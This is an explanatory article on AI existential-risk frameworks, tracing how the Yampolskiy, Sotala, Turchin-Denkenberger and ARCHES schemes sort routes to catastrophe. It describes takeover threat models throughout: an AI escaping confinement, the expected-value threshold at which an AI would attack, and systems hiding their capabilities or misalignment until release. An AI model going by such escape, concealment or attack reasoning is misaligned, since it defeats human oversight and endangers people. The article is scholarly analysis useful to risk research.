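# How the AI risk frameworks of the 2020s reorganized earlier lists of routes to AI catastrophe

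## The early lists of routes to AI catastrophe

An AI risk framework is a set of categories for sorting the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale. Researchers, AI companies and governments have published many of them since 2020. Between 2015 and 2018, a few authors tried to list every way they could think of that advanced AI might end in disaster. The later frameworks kept much of this material, reorganized it, dropped some of it and added to the rest.

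The outcome that matters most in this literature is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, and *Existential risk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, quotes his original wording. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide these into futures where civilization collapses irreversibly and futures where humans permanently lose influence over its direction. They note that people could lose this influence while remaining materially comfortable. A *route*, or pathway, is a sequence of events by which AI leads to an existential catastrophe.

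For years most authors focused on one route. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, reduces the argument for it to three steps. First, a sudden jump in AI progress produces a single system able to dominate the rest of the world. Second, almost any goal that system might have leads to disaster, because gathering resources and preventing interference help with nearly every goal. Third, building the system therefore ends in existential catastrophe unless its designers take great care.

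Two terms from this argument recur often. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, means that one actor, human or AI, has enough power to dominate the world.

### Arguments with many branches

Critics can attack a three-step argument at any step. Kaj Sotala, then writing for the Foundational Research Institute, a research group, conceded in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that critics are right to object to very specific scenarios with "lots of burdensome details". He responded by collecting alternatives. According to the publisher's abstract, the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, covers several ways for things to go wrong, "any one of which could lead to disaster".

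Logicians call a statement of the form "A or B or C" a disjunction, and an argument that many routes exist and that any one of them suffices is therefore *disjunctive*. A conjunctive argument needs A and B and C together. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, spells out the difference in probability. A conjunctive disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition. A disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as its most likely route. In symbols, if the routes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

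max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one route occurs) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

The total probability of catastrophe can vary widely depending on how the routes relate to each other. In an invented example, five routes each have a probability of 5 percent. If one occurring doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If no two can occur together, it is 25 percent. If all five describe the same event, it is 5 percent.

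A case in between is more realistic for AI. Suppose that every route requires a misaligned system, that the chance of anyone building one is 10 percent, and that each route then leads to catastrophe half the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a probability of 5 percent, but the total is now 0.10 × (1 − 0.5⁵), a little under 10 percent, because all five routes depend on someone building a misaligned system. A long list is therefore weaker evidence of high risk than its length suggests until somebody has checked its entries for common causes. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly want alternative routes and "shared vulnerabilities" examined before anyone draws conclusions about overall risk from blocking one pathway.

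Real cases mix the two forms. The EA Forum entry calls both pure models simplifications and gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

Checking for common causes is hard in a *catalogue*, a list of routes that may be incomplete or have overlapping entries. A *framework*, as used here, is a set of categories derived from a stated sorting principle, and the feature it sorts by is its classification axis. A good axis yields categories that are *exhaustive*, so that every case falls into at least one, and *mutually exclusive*, so that no case falls into more than one. Whether anybody intended the harm is such an axis, as long as people agree on what counts as intending. One can always add a new story to a catalogue, but if the story fits none of a framework's categories, the framework is flawed.

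The older lists differ from the later frameworks only in degree, since the three main lists of the 2010s all sorted their entries to some extent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the coverage and categories of the broad overviews in this literature "fairly subjective", and those overviews include several of the later frameworks. But Chin counts two of the older lists among the attempts to organize the risks along definite dimensions. The older lists are catalogues because they express doubt that their entries are complete or separate from one another.

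### How a system comes to be dangerous

The earliest of the three lists is *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He believed that nobody had yet classified such pathways systematically. He combined four causes with two stages, before and after deployment, to make eight categories. The examples below are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
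|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Malicious software or weapons; sabotage by an insider | Hackers who reverse the system's goal |
| By mistake | Goals at odds with human values; an unvetted person's mind copied into a computer | A misheard or badly considered command |
| Environment | A program extracted from an extraterrestrial radio signal | A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory |
| Independently | A self-improving system that acquires goals of its own | A system that passes every test for years and then takes over |

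Most safety research at the time dealt with design mistakes. Yampolskiy thought the "on purpose" row was more important because a malicious designer can deliberately build in every other kind of flaw. He also argued that skeptics often dismiss warnings about AI by saying that the feared behavior depends on how engineers implement the system and may never appear, which is no answer when someone has deliberately made the system dangerous.

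The grid sorts AI systems by how they became dangerous, as a variation on one of his examples shows. If a hacker flips a single sign in the goal of a deployed medical system, so that it tries to maximize cancer cases instead of curing them, the case falls under "on purpose, after deployment". If a cosmic ray flips the same sign, the case falls under "environment", and if a programmer mistyped it, under "by mistake, before deployment". The system does the same thing in all three cases. The distinction matters for prevention, since security against intruders, error-correcting memory and code review are different jobs. It is of little help in predicting what happens next, because the grid covers only what happens up to the moment the system becomes dangerous.

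The grid's cells also overlap. Yampolskiy wrote that most of the problems could go into several categories and that he had put each where it seemed most likely to occur. He found the line between the two stages "very blurry" for self-improving systems, and proposed dividing them instead at the point where the system passes human ability. He also set no minimum level of harm, so technological unemployment appears as a mild form of danger on the same scale as the end of humanity. He described the paper as "essentially a classified list". Later authors nonetheless reused both of the grid's questions, about cause and about timing.

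### How a system gains power and freedom

Sotala's chapter begins roughly where Yampolskiy's grid ends. It appeared in 2018 in a volume that Yampolskiy edited, and a Polish translation came out in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*. In Sotala's account, the case for AI risk combines a claim about capability (an AI could become able to do grave damage) with a claim about values (it might act on values at odds with humanity's). He wrote about capability and mostly left values to others. His chapter sets out separate questions, each with its own options.

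| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| How large is the AI's advantage? | Decisive; major |
| How capable is the AI when it stops cooperating? | Anything from very low to very high |
| Where does its capability come from? | A takeoff by one AI; a takeoff by many AIs together; a few crucial capabilities; a gradual shift of power |
| How does it become free to act? | Escape; voluntary release; confinement in name only |
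| How many AIs are there? | One; several |

The "major" option in the top row is Sotala's own addition. An AI has a major strategic advantage when it can cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as one that kills at least ten million people. He argued for this lower threshold with the case of an AI that destroys most of humanity and itself. Such an AI never dominates the world, so it has no decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but the result is clearly a catastrophe.

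A lower threshold also covers systems that are far from superintelligent. An AI might need only a few crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a world war.

One takeoff route is the *hardware overhang*, in which computers get cheaper and faster for years while nobody knows how to write a generally intelligent program. When somebody finds the algorithm, enough hardware already exists to run thousands or millions of copies.

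The ways an AI could become free are less technical. It might escape, but its owners might also release it for profit, for criminal purposes, because they believe it has rights or wrongly think it is safe, or out of desperation, for example when they are losing a war. Sotala cites legal work on how easy such a release could be in the United States, where a person can register a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that puts an AI in charge, and withdraw. An AI might also stay formally confined while its employers follow all its advice, because no manager wants to overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

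The row about cooperation rests on a small model by the researcher Carl Shulman. Let P be the system's estimate of its chance of success if it attacks, and let U stand for the value of each outcome by its own lights. Attack is then the rational choice when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

which rearranges to

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)]

Suppose an AI system values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It attacks only if it puts its chance of success above 40 percent. If a rival AI then appears that will probably seize control first, cooperation might be worth only 5. The threshold drops to 5 percent, although the system is no more capable than before. This is why Sotala treats the number of AIs as a separate question, and why the older story, in which a lone AI waits for overwhelming power,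 need not be the usual pattern.

A scenario in this scheme combines one choice from each row. Sotala works out four, including the old story of escape and sudden takeover. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because they benefit from it, until the systems make all the decisions. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak and misaligned systems attack early, each expecting a stronger rival, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

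The chapter is less disjunctive than its title, however. Sotala's diagrams join the options within a row by "or", but the rows themselves are joined by "and", because an AI has to become both capable and free to act. He built on a fault tree by the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, which is a diagram of the conditions that must hold for an accident to happen. The top of that tree has another "and", between an AI gaining the power to dominate and its actions being unsafe. However many ways an AI could become powerful, they matter little if engineers find a dependable way to give systems good values. Most of the disjunction concerns capability, as Sotala intended, and a critic who rejects the claim about values can still reject most of the structure at once.

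His entries overlap as well. In an earlier blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) listed four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and added that none excluded the others. For instance, an AI that had built up power slowly might discover a way to become much more powerful.

### When the danger comes, and who brings it about

The most ambitious list was Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which arranged several dozen scenarios in one large table. Its rows are ordered by the AI's power. *Narrow AI* is skilled in a single domain. *Young AI* is somewhat above human level, already improving itself, and still at risk of being switched off. *Mature AI* has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it. The columns show which agents cause the disaster: humans (by error, terrorism, or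 accepting a small risk for private gain), the AI, the two together through a bad relationship, many agents interacting, or none.

Classifying the routes by power and agency had a practical purpose. Power correlates with time, so the rows indicate how long people have to prepare. Agency indicates whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI.

At the narrow level, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus with some AI in it that spreads through cars, factories and home robots and turns them on people. At the young level, the danger comes from haste. If about a hundred teams are working on general AI and their successes are spread evenly over two years, the median gap between one success and the next is about seven days. A system with a week's lead might provoke a nuclear war to stop its rivals. The seven-day figure depends on the even spacing,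 which they assume without defending it, but the worry would still apply if the gap were longer. At the mature level, the oddest entry is *halting*: an AI that runs the world's infrastructure stops working, because of a bug or because it concludes that its goals are arbitrary, and everything that depends on it stops too.

Turchin and Denkenberger hoped to map the future by "creating exhaustive taxonomies", though in the same introduction they judged it likely that some of the most serious scenarios were missing. Arranging the risks in a table led them to neglected cases, including threats from young AI and from AI that halts. But many cells are empty, and the table doesn't show whether those scenarios are impossible or just unexplored. Because the categories overlap, they also proposed a rule of thumb. Accidents usually combine failures at several levels, as at Chernobyl, but most have a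 main contributor, and they argued that prevention should concentrate on it.

Their definition of catastrophe was narrower than Bostrom's. It covered extinction and the end of civilization but expressly excluded other losses of human potential. In one of their scenarios, an AI takes over, has no interest in people, and leaves for space after making sure that nobody on Earth can build a competitor. Humanity lives on much as it does today but can never leave Earth. Under Bostrom's definition this is already an existential catastrophe, but under theirs it becomes one only if something further goes wrong, such as a pandemic that people could have stopped with the AI they can no longer build.

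### One system, built by one team

The three lists differ, but all treat a single AI system as the default case. Yampolskiy asks how a single system went wrong. Sotala describes the usual account of his day, in which a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, and he presents his alternatives as departures from it. In Turchin and Denkenberger's explicit baseline, one AI crosses the threshold of self-improvement, outruns all others and becomes a *singleton*, a single power in charge of the world. They compare every other scenario with that one.

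Each list also went beyond the default scenario. Yampolskiy remarked that a group of individually safe AIs might be dangerous together, and that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous for people. Sotala included a gradual takeover and a row for the number of systems. Turchin and Denkenberger went furthest, with a column for arms races and similar traps in which every party acts rationally and all end up worse off. That column includes an automated economy that continues without needing humans and slowly pushes them out.

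These ideas had little room to grow in layouts made for something else. In Yampolskiy's paper, groups of AIs and wars between them get a sentence or so each. Turchin and Denkenberger's table has an entry for a cold war between two AIs, but their ladder of AI power contains no rung for two mature rivals, so the entry stands in the row for the singleton, where by definition there is only one. Taking many systems and many builders as the normal case required a different starting point, and that is where the first of the later frameworks began:

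- **2020:** Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish a research agenda built on *prepotence*, the property of an AI technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humans could not stop, and on *multiplicity*, the presence of many AI systems and many human stakeholders.
- **2021:** A survey asks AI safety and governance researchers how likely they find a set of competing scenarios.
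- **2022:** Researchers at DeepMind sort existing threat models, meaning accounts of how AI of a certain kind gets built and then causes catastrophe, by technical cause.
- **2023:** Critch and Stuart Russell sort by accountability and arrive at six types of risk.
- **2023:** The Center for AI Safety names four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs.
- **2025:** Google DeepMind adopts four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.
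- **2025:** The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks, among them loss of control.

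## Prepotence and multiplicity in the 2020 research directions

The first of these frameworks appeared in a guide for computer scientists, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). The guide set out twenty-nine directions for technical research and considered how each might lower the risk of human extinction or, if pursued carelessly, raise it. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for researchers who already took the possibility of extinction seriously, and did not argue that it was likely. To connect research to extinction, they first had to describe how AI might cause it.

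ARCHES cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but none of the three lists of the 2010s. It still includes many of the older routes, arranged differently. It uses "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom does, to mean only human extinction, because people can agree more easily on whether humanity has died out than on whether it has lost its potential.

### Defining AI by what it does to the Earth

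Bostrom's argument starts from how intelligent an AI system is. Critch and Krueger start from what happens to the Earth. An AI system or technology is *prepotent* if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- *At least as impactful as humanity.* The effects would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
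- *Unstoppable to humanity.* No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the effects, even if everyone in the group agreed to. Altering the effects doesn't count as stopping them. If people could only influence which continent a system covered with factories first, they would not have stopped it.

Under the clause about agreement, a system is not prepotent if everyone acting together could switch it off, even if governments fail to agree to do so. Critch and Krueger warn elsewhere that it might be politically impossible to shut down a system that runs food distribution, for example. Such a system could be very dangerous without being prepotent.

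Prepotence sits between two other categories, and each row of this table is a subset of the one above it.

| Category | Effect of deployment | What humans can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Changes the Earth about as much as humanity has | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | Changes it that much, unstoppably | Perhaps steer the change |
| Unsurvivable AI | Changes it so that humans cannot live there | Nothing that prevents extinction |

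Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, introduced the term *transformative AI* in 2016. It corresponds roughly to the first condition for prepotence alone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that AI progress that disempowered all humans would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. A system can also become prepotent after its release, for instance by gaining abilities while in use. Critch and Krueger count that moment as a deployment of prepotent AI, because humans lose control from then on, just as they would if the system had been prepotent at release.

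Prepotence differs from *superintelligence*, which Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger accept that such a system could plausibly threaten humanity, but they object to starting with superintelligence because a system doesn't need all these abilities to be dangerous. They also object that Bostrom's reasons for thinking a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume that it behaves roughly like a rational agent pursuing goals, which may not be true of every dangerous technology. CHAI described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and more likely to come first (*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, 2020).

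### Three capabilities and two hard cases

Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any of which might be enough to make an AI technology prepotent.

*Technological autonomy* is a system's ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research. Such a system might build prepotent systems. It might also expand its own industry until humans were as helpless against it as wild animals are against human industry. *Replication speed* is a system's ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. *Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

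They offer these as evidence that prepotence is possible in principle, but the support is uneven. Technological autonomy is a demanding requirement. Within science and engineering, it is arguably stricter than Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require a system to outperform all the experts working together. For social acumen, they cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's influential use of language during political unrest. That case shows that words can help bring about mass murder, but it is weak evidence that persuasion can make anything unstoppable, because other countries eventually defeated the regime.

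The example for replication speed is better. A virus can destroy a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any sense and only has to get past the immune system.

The analogy carries over to software that has enough access to the physical world. A program of low general intelligence might copy itself onto every networked computer in the world within a day. If the copies only crashed the machines, people could cut the power, wipe the disks and start again. Many might die in the meantime for lack of working hospitals and payment systems, but the program would not be prepotent, because people could end its effects. If the copies also ran mines, chip plants and robots, and used them to build more hardware faster than engineers and armies could shut the plants down, the program would meet both conditions without ever making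 a plan or understanding a human being. The narrow AI virus in Turchin and Denkenberger's table, which spreads through cars, factories and home robots, falls somewhere between these two cases. The definition doesn't settle whether such a virus is prepotent, because Critch and Krueger do not specify how long a recovery may take, or how much people may lose, before a change stops being reversible.

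Critch and Krueger devised the second hard case, in which idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations, which run without people, to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Similar companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the rest. If some combination of these companies can sustain and expand an economy without humans, people have nothing left to trade and lose their leverage over it. Critch and Krueger write that the machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent. Their definitions allow this because an "AI system" in ARCHES is any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same maker. Critch later developed a scenario of this kind, which he called the production web.

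An economy that grew at industrial scale without humans would easily be transformative. It is less clear that it would be unstoppable, because people with nothing to sell may still control the courts, the electricity grid and the army, and could close the companies by force if they all agreed. The economy becomes prepotent only once it can withstand that. People might not notice when this happens, because it doesn't coincide with the release of a new system, and closing any single company may still be easy.

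### Why unstoppable change would probably be fatal

An unstoppable change could in principle be a good one. Critch and Krueger argue that it would probably be fatal unless somebody took great care, and they call their reasoning the *Human Fragility Argument*. It runs as follows:

1. Humans can survive only under very specific physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water and complex digestible food, and temperature, air pressure, radiation and toxins must stay within certain limits. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
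2. A prepotent AI changes the Earth on a global scale, and humans cannot stop or reverse the changes.
3. Many kinds of change, if they compound over time, would eventually violate one of the conditions for human life, even if they did little harm at first.
4. Therefore, deploying a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

This argument serves the same purpose as the claim, in the older case for AI risk, that almost any goal leads to disaster. But it has no premise about goals, so it applies equally to a planning superintelligence, a mindless replicator and an economy of competing firms.

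The first premise is a biological fact and the second is true by definition, so the argument's strength depends mostly on the third. A later work, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), gives possible examples of such changes: an AI seeking more computing power could cover the land, including cities, with data centers, and one seeking more energy could capture the sunlight that life depends on.

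The argument for the third premise is itself disjunctive. Critch and Krueger grant that any particular way of making the Earth unlivable is improbable, but there are many such ways and any one would be enough. As an invented example, suppose a prepotent system puts ten vital conditions at risk, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. They are unlikely to be independent, though. A system whose makers ensured that it left the oxygen alone would probably leave the water alone too, so the overall risk depends mostly on how much care the makers took.

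Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which humans would almost certainly be unable to live on, but they concede that nobody would build an AI by drawing one at random. The chance of survival depends on which systems people would actually build, and so on how much coordinated effort they put into safety. Critch and Krueger do not estimate that chance, but they point to two lines of research on accidents that suggest opposite answers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. Studies of "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, suggest that good management can keep dangerous systems running for decades without incident. These studies are less reassuring about prepotent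 AI, because the organizations can correct mistakes as they go, while people could not reverse the effects of a prepotent system.

Critch concluded in a 2020 podcast interview, which *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length, that because of human frailty nobody should build prepotent AI at all. In ARCHES, he and Krueger had similarly asked why people should take the risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that they can still stop.

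### Misaligned as unsurvivable

ARCHES calls a prepotent AI system *misaligned* if it is *unsurvivable*, meaning that its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. "Misaligned prepotent AI" (MPAI) and "unsurvivable AI" therefore name the same category. Critch and Krueger chose survival as the threshold because people want different things, which makes alignment with all of humanity hard to define, but nearly everyone agrees that an unsurvivable world would be bad.

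The second name is less misleading, because misalignment usually concerns goals. If a terrorist group builds a system to kill everyone and it does so, the system has pursued the goal its designers intended, yet it is MPAI. Conversely, a system might ignore its designers, take permanent control of the Earth, and keep people healthy but powerless. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* shows that Critch raised a similar case in the interview, describing a system that looks after people without letting them control it. Such a system is prepotent but survivable, so it is not MPAI, though the permanent loss of control could well be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

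Critch and Krueger leave two other difficulties open. One is that humanity might die out even though it could have saved itself at every point. They call AI that leads to this outcome "extinctive" rather than unsurvivable and mostly set it aside. They also do not define what it means to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. If one system builds another that makes the Earth unlivable, it is unclear whether the first system also brought about those conditions.

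### A decision tree for developers

Critch and Krueger then sort the ways people could come to deploy unsurvivable AI. Because they write for AI developers, they group these by the developers' relationship to the deployment. To classify a case, one goes down a list of questions and stops at the first yes.

| Question | Type if yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was there no single team mainly responsible for developing it? | 1a: uncoordinated development | One group's deployed system acquires a missing ability from another group's open-source algorithm |
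| Did the team fail to recognize that it was or would become prepotent? | 1b: unrecognized prepotence | A system gains abilities after release and surprises its makers |
| Did the team fail to recognize that it was or would become unsurvivable? | 1c: unrecognized misalignment | A team knowingly uses a prepotent system to improve the world and overestimates its alignment |
| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? | 1d: involuntary deployment | Hackers steal a system that its makers were studying because they suspected it was dangerous |
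| Otherwise | 1e: voluntary deployment | Somebody indifferent to human survival deploys it |

The last type covers every remaining case, so the types are exhaustive. They are also mutually exclusive as long as each question in the tree has a clear answer. None of the catalogues of the 2010s had both properties. An answer can be unclear, for instance when members of a team disagree about what they have built, and Critch and Krueger suggest that type 1a may then be the better description.

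The first yes determines a case's type, so the tree sometimes hides the feature that seems most important. Suppose thieves steal a system from a laboratory and deploy it, and humanity dies out. The tree classifies this as an involuntary deployment if the laboratory knew how dangerous the system was, but as unrecognized prepotence if the laboratory believed it was harmless. The tree is meant for people who can change what developers know and do, so someone guarding a laboratory against thieves would want a different one.

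The older routes by which an AI gets free, which formed one row of Sotala's scheme, are spread across several branches of Critch and Krueger's. If an AI acquires the goal of being deployed and gets out against its makers' wishes, that counts as involuntary deployment, as theft does. If it hides its abilities until its makers release it, the type is unrecognized prepotence, and if it hides only its misalignment, the type is unrecognized misalignment. Critch and Krueger add that a system can hide these things without intending to deceive, because if people keep the systems that look harmless and discard the others, this selection can favor systems that conceal what they can do.

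Voluntary release also falls under two types. Owners who free an AI because they wrongly think it is safe have failed to recognize misalignment. Owners who know what will happen and release it anyway fall under voluntary deployment, for which Critch and Krueger give three motives: indifference, malice, and confusion by a bad moral argument, possibly one that an AI supplied. Their example of malice, a military or terrorist organization that hopes to control an unsurvivable system and threaten its enemies with it, doesn't quite fit. An organization that believes it can control the system has presumably not recognized that deployment would be unsurvivable, so it belongs under type 1c.

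One kind of involuntary deployment has no clear counterpart in Yampolskiy's grid. A war between humans might leave people with too few resources, or too little ability to cooperate, to survive the effects of an AI system already in use. Yampolskiy sorted systems by how they became dangerous, but this system becomes unsurvivable only because humanity has changed.

### Conditions that make every type more likely

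The five types form Tier 1, the risks one causal step away from unsurvivability. Tier 2 consists of social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. Critch and Krueger describe four and say there may be others.

In an *unsafe development race*, teams compete for the wealth or power that the best system would bring, and they divert resources from safety. This raises the probability of all five types. Developers in a hurry are more likely to fail to coordinate, or to overlook prepotence or misalignment. Their security against theft and accidental release is also weaker, and a military group that is losing might deploy a dangerous system in desperation.

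*Economic displacement* is the process behind the automated economy, in which people lose their economic role to AI systems until they can no longer bid for humanity's preservation. It leads to uncoordinated development because no one is responsible for the economy as a whole. *Human enfeeblement* means that people grow physically or mentally weaker because machines do their work and thinking for them. They may then mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations, including ones unrelated to AI. Critch and Krueger want societies to track attention span, literacy, numeracy and physical health so that they would notice a widespread decline.

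The last condition, *discourse impairment*, means people can no longer discuss extinction risk from AI properly. Too many false alarms could discredit the subject, political parties could adopt opposing positions on it, researchers could stop sharing information they consider dangerous, or the public could dismiss it as science fiction. None of the twenty-nine research directions addresses this condition, and Critch and Krueger leave it to social scientists.

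The catalogues list races alongside accidents and malice. Separating causes, such as races, from events makes the arithmetic clearer. Because no event belongs to two types, the probability that an unsurvivable deployment ever happens is the sum of the probabilities that the first one is of type 1a, 1b, 1c, 1d or 1e. The entries of an overlapping catalogue can't be added up this way. But the five types are not five independent reasons to worry, since a single race could raise all five probabilities and ending it could lower them all.

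### From one human and one AI to many

The tree has a branch for systems that no single team developed, but Critch and Krueger observed that most AI safety research dealt with one AI system and one user. They described the relationship between people and AI as *delegation*, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more systems. They preferred this word to "alignment" partly because it doesn't require an AI to have a perspective of its own. It also extends easily to groups, whereas with many people and many systems it is unclear whether alignment should hold between each system and its owner or between all the systems together and everyone.

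The notation lists human stakeholders first and AI systems second. In *single/single* delegation, one stakeholder (a person or a sufficiently unified institution) delegates to one AI system. *Single/multi* means one stakeholder and several systems, *multi/single* several stakeholders and one system, and *multi/multi* several of both. In each case, people need three abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do, *instruction* is conveying what it should do, and *control* is keeping or regaining command when the other two fail.

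Adding more humans or more AI systems brings new problems. It may be safe to shut down one AI system but not a hundred at once, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do. A partial shutdown can be worse, just as taking off is normally safe for a pilot but not if the air traffic controllers have all stopped working. Critch and Krueger assign twelve of their research directions to single/single delegation, eight to single/multi, five to multi/single and only four to multi/multi.

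They expect the simple case not to last. The *multiplicity thesis* states that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to a single powerful AI system, incentives will probably exist for more stakeholders and more systems to become involved. Two of the incentives multiply the people:

- Outsiders want to own the system or share control of it because its effects could be so large.
- The system's creators disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and hadn't settled the matter.

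The other two multiply the systems:

- The creators can make money by copying the system and selling it.
- Rival research groups see what the system can do and have intellectual and economic reasons to reproduce it.

The multiplicity thesis is about incentives, and people might be unable to act on them. If the first powerful system gained a decisive strategic advantage within days, its rivals' wish to copy it would make no difference. The thesis therefore conflicts with the older story of a lone AI mainly over how much time would pass between the first powerful system and the next. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed seven days, which shows how little anyone knew about this interval.

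### Would single/single solutions be enough?

Critch and Krueger present two views of what would follow if researchers solved single/single delegation and many AI systems then appeared, each faithful to its own user. Optimists expect people to coordinate by non-technical means, either to prevent prepotent AI or to keep it safe. They can point to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of ozone-depleting chemicals fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, and to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

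Pessimists expect people to struggle unless researchers develop technical solutions in advance for settings with many users and many AI systems. Their examples are the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which competitors' trading algorithms caused by interacting, and the First World War, in which military leaders did not yet know how to fight with or against machine guns and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans suddenly become able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution could also multiply before anyone regulated it, or many groups could try to seize power at once.

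Much of the disagreement is about speed. Fourteen years was enough time to protect the ozone layer, but would be far too long for a change on the scale of the thought experiment. If AI abilities spread gradually, regulators and courts have time to adapt, and the thought experiment has little relevance because it assumes a sudden jump. The flash crash is also weaker evidence than it seems, since prices largely recovered the same day. Critch and Krueger make no prediction, but conclude that it is wise to solve the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers. That is reasonable even for someone who thinks the optimists are probably right.

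In interview passages that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes, Critch argued that companies will eventually solve single/single alignment because nobody can sell a powerful system that doesn't do what customers want. Once they have solved it, AI will move from the laboratory into the economy, and the time to prepare for many interacting systems will run out. Progress on alignment could therefore bring the danger closer. The Future of Life Institute, which published the interview, summarizes what Critch considers the likeliest source of existential risk as externalities from competition between many AI systems and stakeholders. Externalities are harms that one party's choices impose on everyone else, such as the air pollution caused by people driving to work. On this view, humanity could die out even if every AI system did what its user wanted.

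The argument's weak point is its claim that commerce will solve the single/single problem. To sell a system, a company needs it only to appear to do what customers want, and type 1c covers developers who mistake that appearance for alignment. Market pressure might produce methods that work well enough for products but fail on systems close to prepotence. Critch and Krueger list this among the side effects of single/single research, since methods that work only on weaker systems could create a false sense of security about stronger ones. If that happens, companies will release many systems into the economy before anyone has reliably aligned even one powerful system.

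## Failure through many systems and by gradual steps

Like Critch and Krueger, several other researchers between 2019 and 2025 described catastrophes that no single hostile AI causes, and these scenarios became categories of their own. They differ from the older story of a lone AI in the number of actors and in speed, two differences that readers often confuse. A scenario is *multipolar* if several AI systems, or several powers that use them, bring about the outcome together, and *unipolar* if one does. A scenario is *gradual* if people lose control or safety through many small steps rather than a single takeover event. Both multipolar and unipolar scenarios can be gradual or sudden.

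| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A lone superintelligence escapes and takes over | Two automated arsenals start a war by mistake |
| Gradual | People hand one decision after another to a single adviser | An economy of competing companies slowly shuts people out |

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an automated war, or "flash war". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with everything it has against any perceived attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The disaster involves many actors but is not gradual.

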